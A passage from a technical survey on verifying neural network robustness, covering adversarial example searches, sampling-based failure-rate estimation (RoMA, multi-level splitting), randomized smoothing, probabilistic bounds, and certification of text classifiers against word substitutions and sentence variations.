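On MNIST, each pixel has a single value, so counts of changed pixels and changed values are directly comparable. The feature-guided search needed about two-thirds more changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack but fewer than JSMA. On CIFAR-10, each pixel has three colour values, so the figure of 5.8 pixels could mean anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values, and it is unclear which attack made the smaller change. The search had more difficulty with large photographs, making between 113 and 287 changes in four examples on VGG-16.

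The search was much faster on a network that had won a public contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard camera images, with accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in each image changed the label, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then tried to make the network label as green each of the 500 images that it had not already labelled green. They succeeded every time, changing an average of 3.23 values, little more than the three colour values of one pixel. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence.

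These changes affect few values but push each one to an extreme, so many of the resulting images would lie outside the L∞ regions that researchers usually check. A proof that the traffic light network is robust to slight changes across the whole image would not show that it is robust to one very bright pixel.

The researchers also printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, an object-detection network, still classified the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. The researchers cited this as evidence against an earlier claim that camera movement makes adversarial examples harmless. The result shows that some failures survive a change of viewpoint, but does not establish how many.

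### A safety theorem with gaps

Wicker and colleagues also claim that an exhaustive version of the search can prove a region safe. They place a grid over the region with a spacing of τ, so that neighbouring grid points differ by τ in one value. According to their theorem, if none of the grid points is an adversarial example, there are none between them either, provided that

τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ

Here ħ is the most that the network's confidence in a label can change per unit of L1 distance, and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that accompanies a change of label. A change of label therefore requires a distance of at least ℓ/ħ. If every input in the region were within τ/2 of a grid point, each would have to share that point's label.

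But most points in the region are further than τ/2 from the nearest grid point. With two inputs and a spacing of 0.1, the middle of each grid square differs from the nearest grid points by 0.05 in both inputs, so its L1 distance from them is 0.1, twice τ/2. With n inputs, the distance is n·τ/2. The L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid points touch but do not overlap, and they fill only 1/n! of the space, which is half for two inputs and less than 1% for five. The proof in the appendix states without justification that the balls cover the region.

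Another problem is that ℓ, as defined, is zero for any network whose confidence changes continuously, so the theorem requires a grid with no spacing. In the two-input network, for example, A has a probability of 50.25% at (1, 0.46) and 49.88% at (1, 0.47), where B wins. Two inputs even closer to the boundary would have an even smaller difference. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test data. This gives a positive number, but inputs outside the data can have a smaller difference, so the guarantee is lost.

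### How the follow-up bounds the error

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, correct both problems. They calculate R, the greatest distance from any input to the nearest grid point, as n·τ/2 for L1, √n·τ/2 for L2 and τ/2 for L∞. (Near the edge of a region, the nearest grid point may lie just outside, so the grid may need to extend a little further.) They also replace ℓ with the top label's lead at each grid point, which a tester can measure. With two labels, the condition at every grid point is

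R ≤ g/(ħ₁ + ħ₂)

where g is the top label's lead there, and ħ₁ and ħ₂ are the limits on how fast the two labels' scores can change. If the condition holds everywhere, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point exceeds the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at most R.

For example, in the diamond of radius 0.4 in the two-input network, A's score can change by at most 1 per unit of L1 distance and B's by at most 2, so A's lead can shrink by at most 3. A's smallest lead at any grid point is 0.1, at (1, 0.4), so R must be no more than 0.1/3. With two inputs, R equals the spacing τ, so a spacing of 1/30 is small enough, and it puts 313 grid points in the diamond. The network labels all of them A, so 313 queries prove the region safe.

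However, the tester needs to know the limits of 1 and 2, which come from the weights. As with DLV, a full grid is also far too large for an image.

The condition is also so strict that it nearly rules out the adversarial examples whose distance the theorem is meant to estimate. If it holds at every grid point, the label can change within the region only at a boundary exactly halfway between grid points. In the diamond of radius 0.5, the two scores tie at the grid point (1, 0.467), so the lead there is zero and the condition fails. The theorem can therefore prove a region safe, but it is of little use for measuring the distance to a failure inside the region.

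Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, computes upper and lower limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Monte Carlo tree search finds adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper limit. A separate search rules out closer grid points, which raises the lower limit. The tester can stop at any time and report both limits, but the lower limit is valid between the grid points only if the condition on R holds.

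The game can also be used to find out which parts of an image matter. In one example, an attacker who can choose pixels from anywhere in a picture of a cat needs to change only two to fool the network. If the attacker may change only one part of the picture, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. An attacker limited to four pixels therefore cannot succeed by changing the grass alone. Restricting the attacker to the grass corresponds to a player I who picks the features that make player II's task hardest.

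### What a failed search shows

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as failed when it uses up its query budget without finding an adversarial example. A larger budget might have changed the result, so a tester who reports a failed search should state the method, the number of queries and the type of distance.

The lowest margin the search reached is also worth reporting. In the diamond of radius 0.5, the score-based search above reduces A's lead from 0.7 to 0.55, 0.4, 0.25 and then 0.1. With a budget of 16 queries, the search stops there without finding a failure, but the steady decline is a clear reason to continue.

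When a search gets stuck, there may be nothing further to find, or the search may be unsuited to the network. The tester can check this by running the same search near an input with a known failure. If it misses that failure, there is little reason to trust its other results. It also helps to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a score-based search, a label-only search and a transfer attack.

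Even a well-designed search cannot always tell a safe region from an unsafe one. In the two-input network, the first 16 queries and their answers are identical for the diamonds of radius 0.4 and 0.5. Four more queries find the failure in the larger diamond. The smaller diamond is safe, but more queries alone cannot prove it.

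## Estimating the failure rate by sampling

Queries alone rarely prove a region safe, but sampling can estimate the probability that a random change to the input within that region causes a wrong label. Solvers and attacks instead look for a single failure anywhere in the region.

In the two-input network, B wins in only 0.4% of the diamond of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), so random noise drawn uniformly from the diamond causes an error about once in 250 inputs. An attacker needs just one such input, and the score-based search in the previous section found one with 20 queries.

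A tester who expects an attacker needs to know whether any failure exists, while a tester concerned about chance events needs to know the failure rate. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) give scratches on a camera lens and communication faults as examples of chance events, and compare them to jet engine failures. Regulators accept that engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it to show that the aircraft as a whole is safe enough.

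A failure rate is also useful after a solver has found a counterexample. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how robust the network is in that case.

The failure rate depends on the kind of noise. If the noise never moves the input more than an L1 distance of 0.4 from (1, 0), the rate is zero, because the smaller diamond is safe. The tester must therefore choose a probability distribution that resembles the noise in use.

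### How many samples are enough

If a fraction p of random inputs fail, n independent samples all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n samples can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000. The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of input values.

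In the diamond of radius 0.5, 100 uniform samples miss every failure about 67% of the time, and 1,000 samples do so about 2% of the time. Estimating the failure rate takes more samples than finding a single failure does. A set of 1,000 samples contains four failures on average, but two or six would not be unusual. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true rate takes about 25,000 samples.

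The result always involves two numbers, such as a failure rate of 0.3% and a confidence of 95%. Mu and Lim object that this makes robustness harder to interpret, because someone has to justify the choice of both numbers.

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Katz cite an aviation guideline that limits extremely improbable failures to at most 10^−9 per operating hour. Showing that fewer than one input in a billion fails would take about three billion samples with no failures.

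### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate rare failures by breaking one small probability into several larger ones. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, needs a number that rises as an input gets closer to failing. For a classifier, they use the highest wrong score minus the correct label's score, which reaches zero when the label is about to change. The method works as follows:

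1. Draw a batch of random inputs and calculate this number for each.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the batch reaches, such as the top 10%. If that level would be above zero, use zero instead. Record the share of inputs that reach the level.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until the batch is full again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. This turns the duplicates into new inputs.
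5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the diamond of radius 0.5, the number is B's score minus A's. With very large batches, the levels would be:

| Round | Level | Share of the batch that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 10% |
| 2 | −0.029 | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 40% |

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4%, the correct failure rate. In a batch of 1,000, each share is based on at least 100 inputs, whereas plain sampling would find only about four failures.

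The random steps also use queries. If each copy takes ten steps, this example needs 21,000 queries, so splitting doesn't meaningfully reduce the number of queries at a failure rate of 0.4%. But at a rate of 10^−9, nine rounds would take about 81,000 queries, compared with billions for plain sampling. The method needs the network's scores but not its weights, and it produces a varied set of failures that developers can study.

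If the region is safe, the level never reaches zero. In the diamond of radius 0.4, for example, B always trails by at least 0.1, so the levels would approach −0.1 and the process would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a minimum probability in advance. If the running estimate falls below it, the program stops and reports a rate of zero.

This result is weaker than a proof because the stopping rule guarantees only that the estimate would have been below the minimum, and the estimate may be wrong. The method can miss an isolated group of failures if the inputs around it score well, because few survivors will move towards it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, chose not to use the technique because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

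### RoMA

Levy and Katz's method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment (RoMA), uses a few hundred or a few thousand samples to estimate failures too rare to appear among them. It fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the network's confidence in wrong labels and calculates how much of the curve lies above a threshold:

1. Make n random changes to an input, each within a fixed distance, and query the network.
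2. For each result, record the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the ends of a distribution, to check whether these values look normal.
4. If they do not, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value v by (v^λ − 1)/λ, or by its logarithm if λ is 0. Software chooses the λ that makes the values look most normal.
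5. Repeat the test. If the values still do not look normal, return "Fail".
6. Otherwise, calculate how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean, and read the failure rate from the normal distribution. If step 4 transformed the values, transform the threshold in the same way.

In one example, the recorded probabilities had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure rate of 4.4%. (Levy and Katz give 1.741 and 4.1%, probably because they used unrounded figures.) Levy and Katz drew 10,000 samples, enough to measure a rate this large by counting failures. The curve is more useful in their second example, where the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean after the transformation and the estimated failure rate was 0.02%.

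RoMA counts a wrong label as a failure only when the network's confidence in it is above a threshold, usually 60%, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. In the two-input network, B's probability never exceeds about 51% in the diamond of radius 0.5, so at a threshold of 60% the true failure rate there is zero, even though the network gives wrong labels.

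### When the scores are not normal

Levy and Katz tested RoMA on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Before the transformation, the values looked normally distributed for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a failure rate for 90.48% of the images at an L∞ distance of 0.04, using 1,000 samples per image. The run took 37 minutes. The average failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, so a single figure for the network would hide large differences between classes.

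If RoMA returns "Fail", Levy and Katz suggest drawing more samples or testing other inputs. More samples may not help, since the test detects departures from normality more easily in a larger sample. Testing other inputs leaves the original one unassessed. If failures are more common around the images that RoMA cannot handle, the averages above are too low.

Passing the test does not prove that the distribution is normal either. A sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about events that happen once in a million, so the estimate for such events depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Levy and Katz nevertheless say that the test guarantees the soundness of the result.

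The two-input network shows that a fitted curve can give a misleading failure rate. In the diamond of radius 0.5, B's score minus A's has a mean of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.177. A normal distribution with these values gives a failure rate of 0.5%, close to the true 0.4%. In the diamond of radius 0.4, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.141, which gives a rate of 0.02%, although the region contains no failures. A normal distribution extends without limit, so it never gives a rate of zero. With 1,000 samples, the Anderson–Darling test would probably reject the normal distribution in both diamonds, but it might not detect a smaller mismatch.

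### A comparison with exact rates

For a small network, an exact method can divide the input region into pieces and calculate the true failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Levy, Ashrov and Katz that compared RoMA's estimates with exact results. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 nodes, the estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and reached its 24-hour limit on slightly larger networks.

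This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate moderate rates, although it comes from a team that includes RoMA's developers. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If "within 1%" means one percentage point, an estimate of zero for the diamond of radius 0.5 would also meet that standard.

### A proposal for regulation

Levy and Perl want regulators to use RoMA to certify AI systems. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be robust but don't set an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the maximum. Any major update requires a new test.

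The upper bound comes from gRoMA, an extension of RoMA to whole classes. It draws random inputs from a class, runs RoMA on those the network labels correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the margin of error. Since gRoMA leaves out inputs the network already mislabels, a regulator would need to measure ordinary accuracy separately.

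Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's automatic emergency brake. They divide the permitted failure rate among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. For example, if glare affected 1% of driving and the failure rate in glare were 10^−7, glare would contribute 10^−9 to the total. They describe the case as a proof of concept but report no measurements from a braking system.

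Levy and Perl's example uses the aviation limit of 10^−9 per operating hour, which this procedure could not verify in practice. For a margin of error of 10^−9 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. Plain sampling would need only 4.6 billion samples, provided that none failed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. It also covers only the error from sampling a limited number of images, not any error in the individual RoMA estimates.

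The units differ too. RoMA estimates a rate per altered input, while the aviation limit applies per hour. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 108,000 images in an hour, so if a single wrong label counted as a failure, the rate per image could be at most about 10^−14.

The proposal is more realistic for systems with a higher acceptable failure rate. Requiring an authority to publish that rate before the test would also be useful with other measurement methods. When the scores are not normally distributed, as often happens with language models given misspelled text, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions that the certificate covers or counting failures exhaustively.

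### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attackers by changing the classifier. Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier that makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, so each input value changes by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that the network gives noisy copies of an input the label A with probability pA, and the next most common label with probability pB. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input within an L2 distance of

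R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. For example, it converts 0.5 to 0 and 0.9 to 1.28. With two labels, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.9, then R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers the network that is easiest to fool among all those that give A with probability pA around the original input. In this worst case, the boundary is straight and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), so every other network with the same pA also keeps A's majority within that distance. The proof holds for any network design, so the tester does not need the weights.

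For the two-input network at (1, 0), noise with σ = 0.2 gives the label A with a probability of about 97.3%. This probability corresponds to 1.93 standard deviations, so the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to return A within an L2 distance of 0.385. The original network's nearest boundary is only slightly farther away, at 0.388. The guarantee also covers the L1 diamond of radius 0.385.

The tester has to estimate pA by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label A, the 3/n rule gives a pA of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.75σ. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 4.5σ. More noise also increases the radius but makes the input harder to recognise.

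Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, which was too difficult for other certified methods at the time. The table shows the best setting for each radius, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An L2 change of 1 can alter each of 100 pixels by 25 levels out of 255.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
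| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the original network mislabels a tiny area close to the input, the correct labels around it can outvote the errors. The smoothed classifier is then right, but a system that uses the original network still fails in that area. Getting the protection requires deploying the smoothed version, which queries the network many times per decision.

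### Guaranteed probability ranges

A tester who has the network's weights can calculate a range that is certain to contain the failure rate. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this by adapting branch and bound. It calculates linear bounds on the network's scores and uses them to find lower and upper limits on the probability of a correct label. If the range is too wide, it splits on a ReLU node that could be either active or inactive and adds up the probabilities from the two cases.

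In the diamond of radius 0.5, linear bounds without a split show that A wins in between 98% and 100% of the area. Splitting on node h2 gives the exact figure, 99.6%. The inactive half of the diamond contributes 50%, because A always wins there, and the active half contributes 49.6%. A tester needs the split to show that A wins in at least 99% of the area, but not to show 95%.

Wang and Tsiotras asked whether networks kept the correct label with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. The table shows the share of questions each method settled within two minutes. PROVEN is an earlier method that uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV splits the inputs instead of the nodes. For BaB-prob, the table gives the result and average time of the better of its two versions.

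| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 nodes | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.25 s) |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 nodes | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 nodes | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% (85 s) |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% (64 s) |

Splitting nodes worked much better than splitting inputs on images, but worse on ACAS Xu. BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it calculates every probability exactly. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by sampling to save time, so each answer has a confidence level, which was above 99.99% for nearly all the questions.

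In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into boxes they call probabilistic hulls. They sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs to decide where to cut, then use CROWN's linear bounds to try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They further divide the boxes for which neither proof succeeds, starting with the most probable. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. For Gaussian noise, the probability of a box has a simple formula, so calculating these limits needs no sampling.

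On nine ACAS Xu networks with 300 nodes each, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds with parallel computing. For one network, the probability of a safe output was between 98.5% and 100%. For another, it was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the failure rate was at least 2.8%. A basic branch-and-bound method did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

Li and colleagues also tested controllers for landing a rocket. These networks have only 100 hidden nodes but nine inputs. The calculations took 13 to 34 seconds, but the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. The ranges were wide partly because they stopped dividing boxes earlier in this test, but they also acknowledge that the method has difficulty with networks that have many inputs.

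Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give up some certainty to get tighter bounds. They run random inputs through the network, record the range of values at each node, and use these ranges instead of the wider ones a verifier would calculate. For example, if the lowest value among 459 samples is −0.4, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of further inputs give a lower value. Since a failure could lie in that 1%, they also estimate how far a value might fall outside the recorded range.

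Marzari and colleagues certified, with at least 99% confidence, radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing. They also obtained answers for some competition problems that leading verifiers had failed to solve. They present the method as an addition to formal verification for cases where a full proof is infeasible.

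## Why images and sensor readings came first, and how text is checked

Nearly all the networks discussed so far classify images or sensor readings. Images get most of the attention, but all 18 clusters that Gopinath and colleagues proved safe with DeepSafe came from the ACAS Xu sensor network, and none from the digit classifier.

### What the early test cases have in common

Handwritten digits and aircraft encounters share four properties that these methods rely on:

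- Every input has the same number of values (784 for a digit, five for an encounter).
- A small change in a value is a small change in what it describes. A pixel gets slightly darker, or the other aircraft is ten metres further away.
- Each input has one correct label.
- The networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, which Reluplex can handle.

Gopinath and colleagues say their approach assumes that every input is a point in Euclidean space, where distances and averages make sense. They also warn that because Reluplex supports only piecewise-linear activation functions, their results may not carry over to networks that use other kinds. Wicker and colleagues describe images as a mature application of neural networks that people had proposed for safety-critical systems.

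Another likely reason is that labelled data were plentiful. MNIST came with 70,000 labels, and the ACAS Xu lookup table could supply millions. Aviation's long tradition of requiring evidence of safety probably also contributed. Researchers working on text faced less pressure to show safety. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, list 11 datasets used to verify text classifiers. Six consist of reviews of films, businesses or products, and only one, a collection of toxic comments, concerns safety.

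Wicker and colleagues suggest a way to apply their search to inputs other than images. The tester divides the input values into meaningful groups, which replace the keypoints used for images. Any regular division will do, because the tree search finds which groups matter. It finds them faster if an expert supplies rough weights. In a sentence, each word could be a group, but the tester would still have to decide what counts as a small change to a word.

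Suppose a program numbers the words in a dictionary, and "good" is 2,001 and "goose" is 2,002. The smallest possible step, from 2,001 to 2,002, changes the meaning completely, and 2,001.5 is not a word. Label-guided clustering would also fail, because the average of two sentences written as word numbers is not a sentence. Text classifiers therefore represent each word by a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses lie close together. Distances between vectors are more meaningful, but most points in the space still don't correspond to any word.

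### Listing the permitted changes

One answer is to list the words that may replace each word, instead of limiting the distance between inputs. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) does this, adapting an attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours, excluding any beyond a maximum distance, in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep opposites such as "good" and "bad" far apart. A language model also rules out any substitute that makes the text much less likely.

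Even short lists of substitute words allow a huge number of sentences. If each of 20 words has eight substitutes, there are nine choices for each word and 9^20, or about 1.2 × 10^19, possible sentences. A computer that tested a million per second would need about 385,000 years to test them all. Jia and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, which can be hundreds of words long. The median review had 10^31 permitted versions, and the review with the most had 10^271.

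If a network treated neighbouring words as identical, it would also have to treat very different words as identical, because chains of neighbours connect them. Jia and colleagues found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single group would contain 19,122, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead calculate bounds that cover every combination at once. For each word in the sentence, they draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its substitutes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) then passes the boxes through the network, calculating lower and upper limits on each node's value. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. The 20-word sentence needs only 180 word vectors and one pass through the network.

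### When the box is too large

The two-input network from the section on constraint solving shows what can go wrong. Suppose its two inputs are the vector of a single word, label A means "positive" and label B means "negative". The word is "good", and its substitutes are "fine" and "great".

| Word | Vector | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.7 |
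| great | (1.2, −0.1) | 1.15 | 0.5 |

The network labels all three words A. The box around them runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in x1 and from −0.1 to 0.4 in x2, so it includes the corner (1.2, 0.4). The network scores B above A there, 1.5 to 1.4, so even a complete verifier would report that corner as a counterexample, although no word has that vector.

The verifier can avoid this by drawing the box later. The sums entering the two hidden nodes are 1 and 0 for "good", 1 and 0.2 for "fine", and 1.15 and 0.1 for "great". With a box around these values, A scores at least 1 and B at most 0.7, which proves that no substitution changes the label. Jia and colleagues also draw the box later, after passing each word vector through an extra layer trained to arrange the words so that a box fits them closely. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development examples.

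*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a simplex instead, which in the example is the triangle with the three words at its corners. A weighted sum over a triangle is always largest and smallest at the corners, so checking the three words gives exact limits for the first layer. The paper applies the method to both character and synonym substitutions, and reports that the resulting classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered text.

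### What word certificates achieved

IBP gives very loose bounds on a network not trained for it. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and IBP's upper bound on the loss under the worst substitution. They began with very small boxes and enlarged them gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the share of certified examples by five percentage points.

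For comparison, they trained some networks normally and others with four extra random versions of each example. They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly changes and combines the most promising ones. For each network, the table gives the accuracy under this attack and the share of examples with a proof that every permitted version gets the correct label. True robust accuracy lies between these two figures. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

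| Network and data | Ordinary training | With random versions added | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| LSTM (recurrent), IMDB | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| Attention, SNLI | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

Training on the bound made the two figures almost equal, so very few examples remain undecided. The SNLI network trained on random versions was still 70.8% accurate under attack, so it could be almost as robust as the certified one, but IBP can prove robustness for only 1.4% of the examples. Certifying 1,000 IMDB reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

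Certified training reduced ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI, and took two to four times as long as normal training. The normally trained network changed its label for one review when "found" was replaced with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". In cases where an attack succeeded, the certified network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence before the attack only 14% of the time, compared with 92% for the normal network.

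A certificate covers only the listed substitutions, not inserted or deleted words. Jia and colleagues left spelling mistakes for later work because each word has many more possible misspellings than listed synonyms. The list can also be wrong. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence implies another. The proof would then guarantee a wrong answer, as a DeepSafe proof does if part of a cluster has a different true label.

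Deleting words raises the opposite problem, that a network may respond too little to what a sentence contains. As Casadio and colleagues describe, Welbl and colleagues (2020) used IBP to verify that a network does not become more confident as words are deleted. Tramèr and colleagues raise a similar concern about digit networks that keep the old label when the image has really changed.

### Drawing regions around whole sentences

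Word lists cannot cover the many ways to express the same thought. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" have almost no words in common. Sentence embeddings address this by representing each sentence as a single vector, with sentences of similar meaning given nearby vectors. A large pre-trained network computes the embedding, and a much smaller network then classifies it.

This restores most of what DeepSafe needs. Every sentence becomes a list of numbers of the same length, and the small classifier can use ReLUs. The average of several embeddings is at least a point in the right space, even if it belongs to no sentence. A tester could therefore run label-guided clustering on embeddings, although Casadio and colleagues choose their regions differently:

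1. Take a sentence from the data and generate variations that should keep its meaning.
2. Embed the sentence and all its variations.
3. Enclose the resulting points in a box.
4. Train the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.
5. Use a verifier to check whether it does.

Variations can alter characters ("Are you a robt?"), words ("Can u tell if you are a chatbot?") or the whole sentence. The whole-sentence variations came from Polyjuice, a program that generates altered sentences, and Vicuna, a chatbot that was asked to rephrase each sentence five times.

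The tightest convex region around the points is their convex hull, which is the triangle in the earlier example. Computing the hull exactly is infeasible in many dimensions, so Casadio and colleagues use boxes and sometimes rotate them to fit better. Suppose three embeddings lie at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 1). An upright box around them has an area of 1, but a box turned 45 degrees has an area of 0.1. The difference can be much greater in 30 dimensions.

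### The embedding gap

A proof about a region of embeddings is useful only if the region contains the sentences it is meant to cover. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. Nobody can reverse the embedding to list those sentences, so it is hard to tell which ones a proof covers.

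Small balls around single sentences are easy to verify but contain few or no other sentences, much as the small balls around MNIST images contained no other images of the same digit. Larger balls contain more sentences but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues measure this trade-off by generating new variations and checking how many fall inside the verified regions. Boxes built from variations did better than balls on both counts, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because their shape was more precise.

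Their training experiments support the same conclusion. Running PGD, the repeated gradient search, inside the boxes during training generally made the classifiers easier to verify than ordinary PGD training in balls or simply adding the variations to the data. Training on whole-sentence variations from Polyjuice helped verification for every kind of region they checked.

A region can also contain sentences that do not belong there. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the listener is human. If the embedding places the second sentence in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rate of such embedding errors along with the share of regions verified. They use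 human ratings and automatic similarity measures to filter out bad variations.

### A text benchmark for verifiers

Casadio and three colleagues turned this method into safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce its description. It uses two collections of questions:

- R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 examples of people asking, or seeming to ask, whether they are talking to a machine. The classifier must recognise real requests, because recent EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Casadio and colleagues put the 680 ambiguous examples with the real requests to be on the safe side.
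- The medical collection has 1,417 health questions and 1,500 others. A chatbot could use the classifier to avoid giving medical advice.

Each embedding has 30 values, and each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes. The verifier must prove that every point in a box gets the positive label. Each of the 1,080 boxes has a limit of 20 seconds, which adds up to exactly the six hours the competition allows.

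All seven tools in the regular track entered this benchmark, probably because the problem has the same form as ACAS Xu. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters, fewer than the 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that calculates the embeddings. A tester can embed a sentence and check whether the embedding falls inside a verified box, but cannot tell from the proof where Sentence-BERT will put a new sentence.

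Casadio and colleagues also verified their classifiers with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and describe their work as the first to use a complete solver of this kind on text. Marabou verified more regions than ERAN, CORA and α,β-CROWN. They attribute this to the precision of Reluplex. The gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN is surprising, because α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, which can also give definite answers for small ReLU networks given enough time. Different time limits or settings may explain part of the gap.

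### Unrolling a recurrent network

Verifying the network that reads the words is harder. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. At word t, a simple version calculates

h(t) = ReLU(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b)

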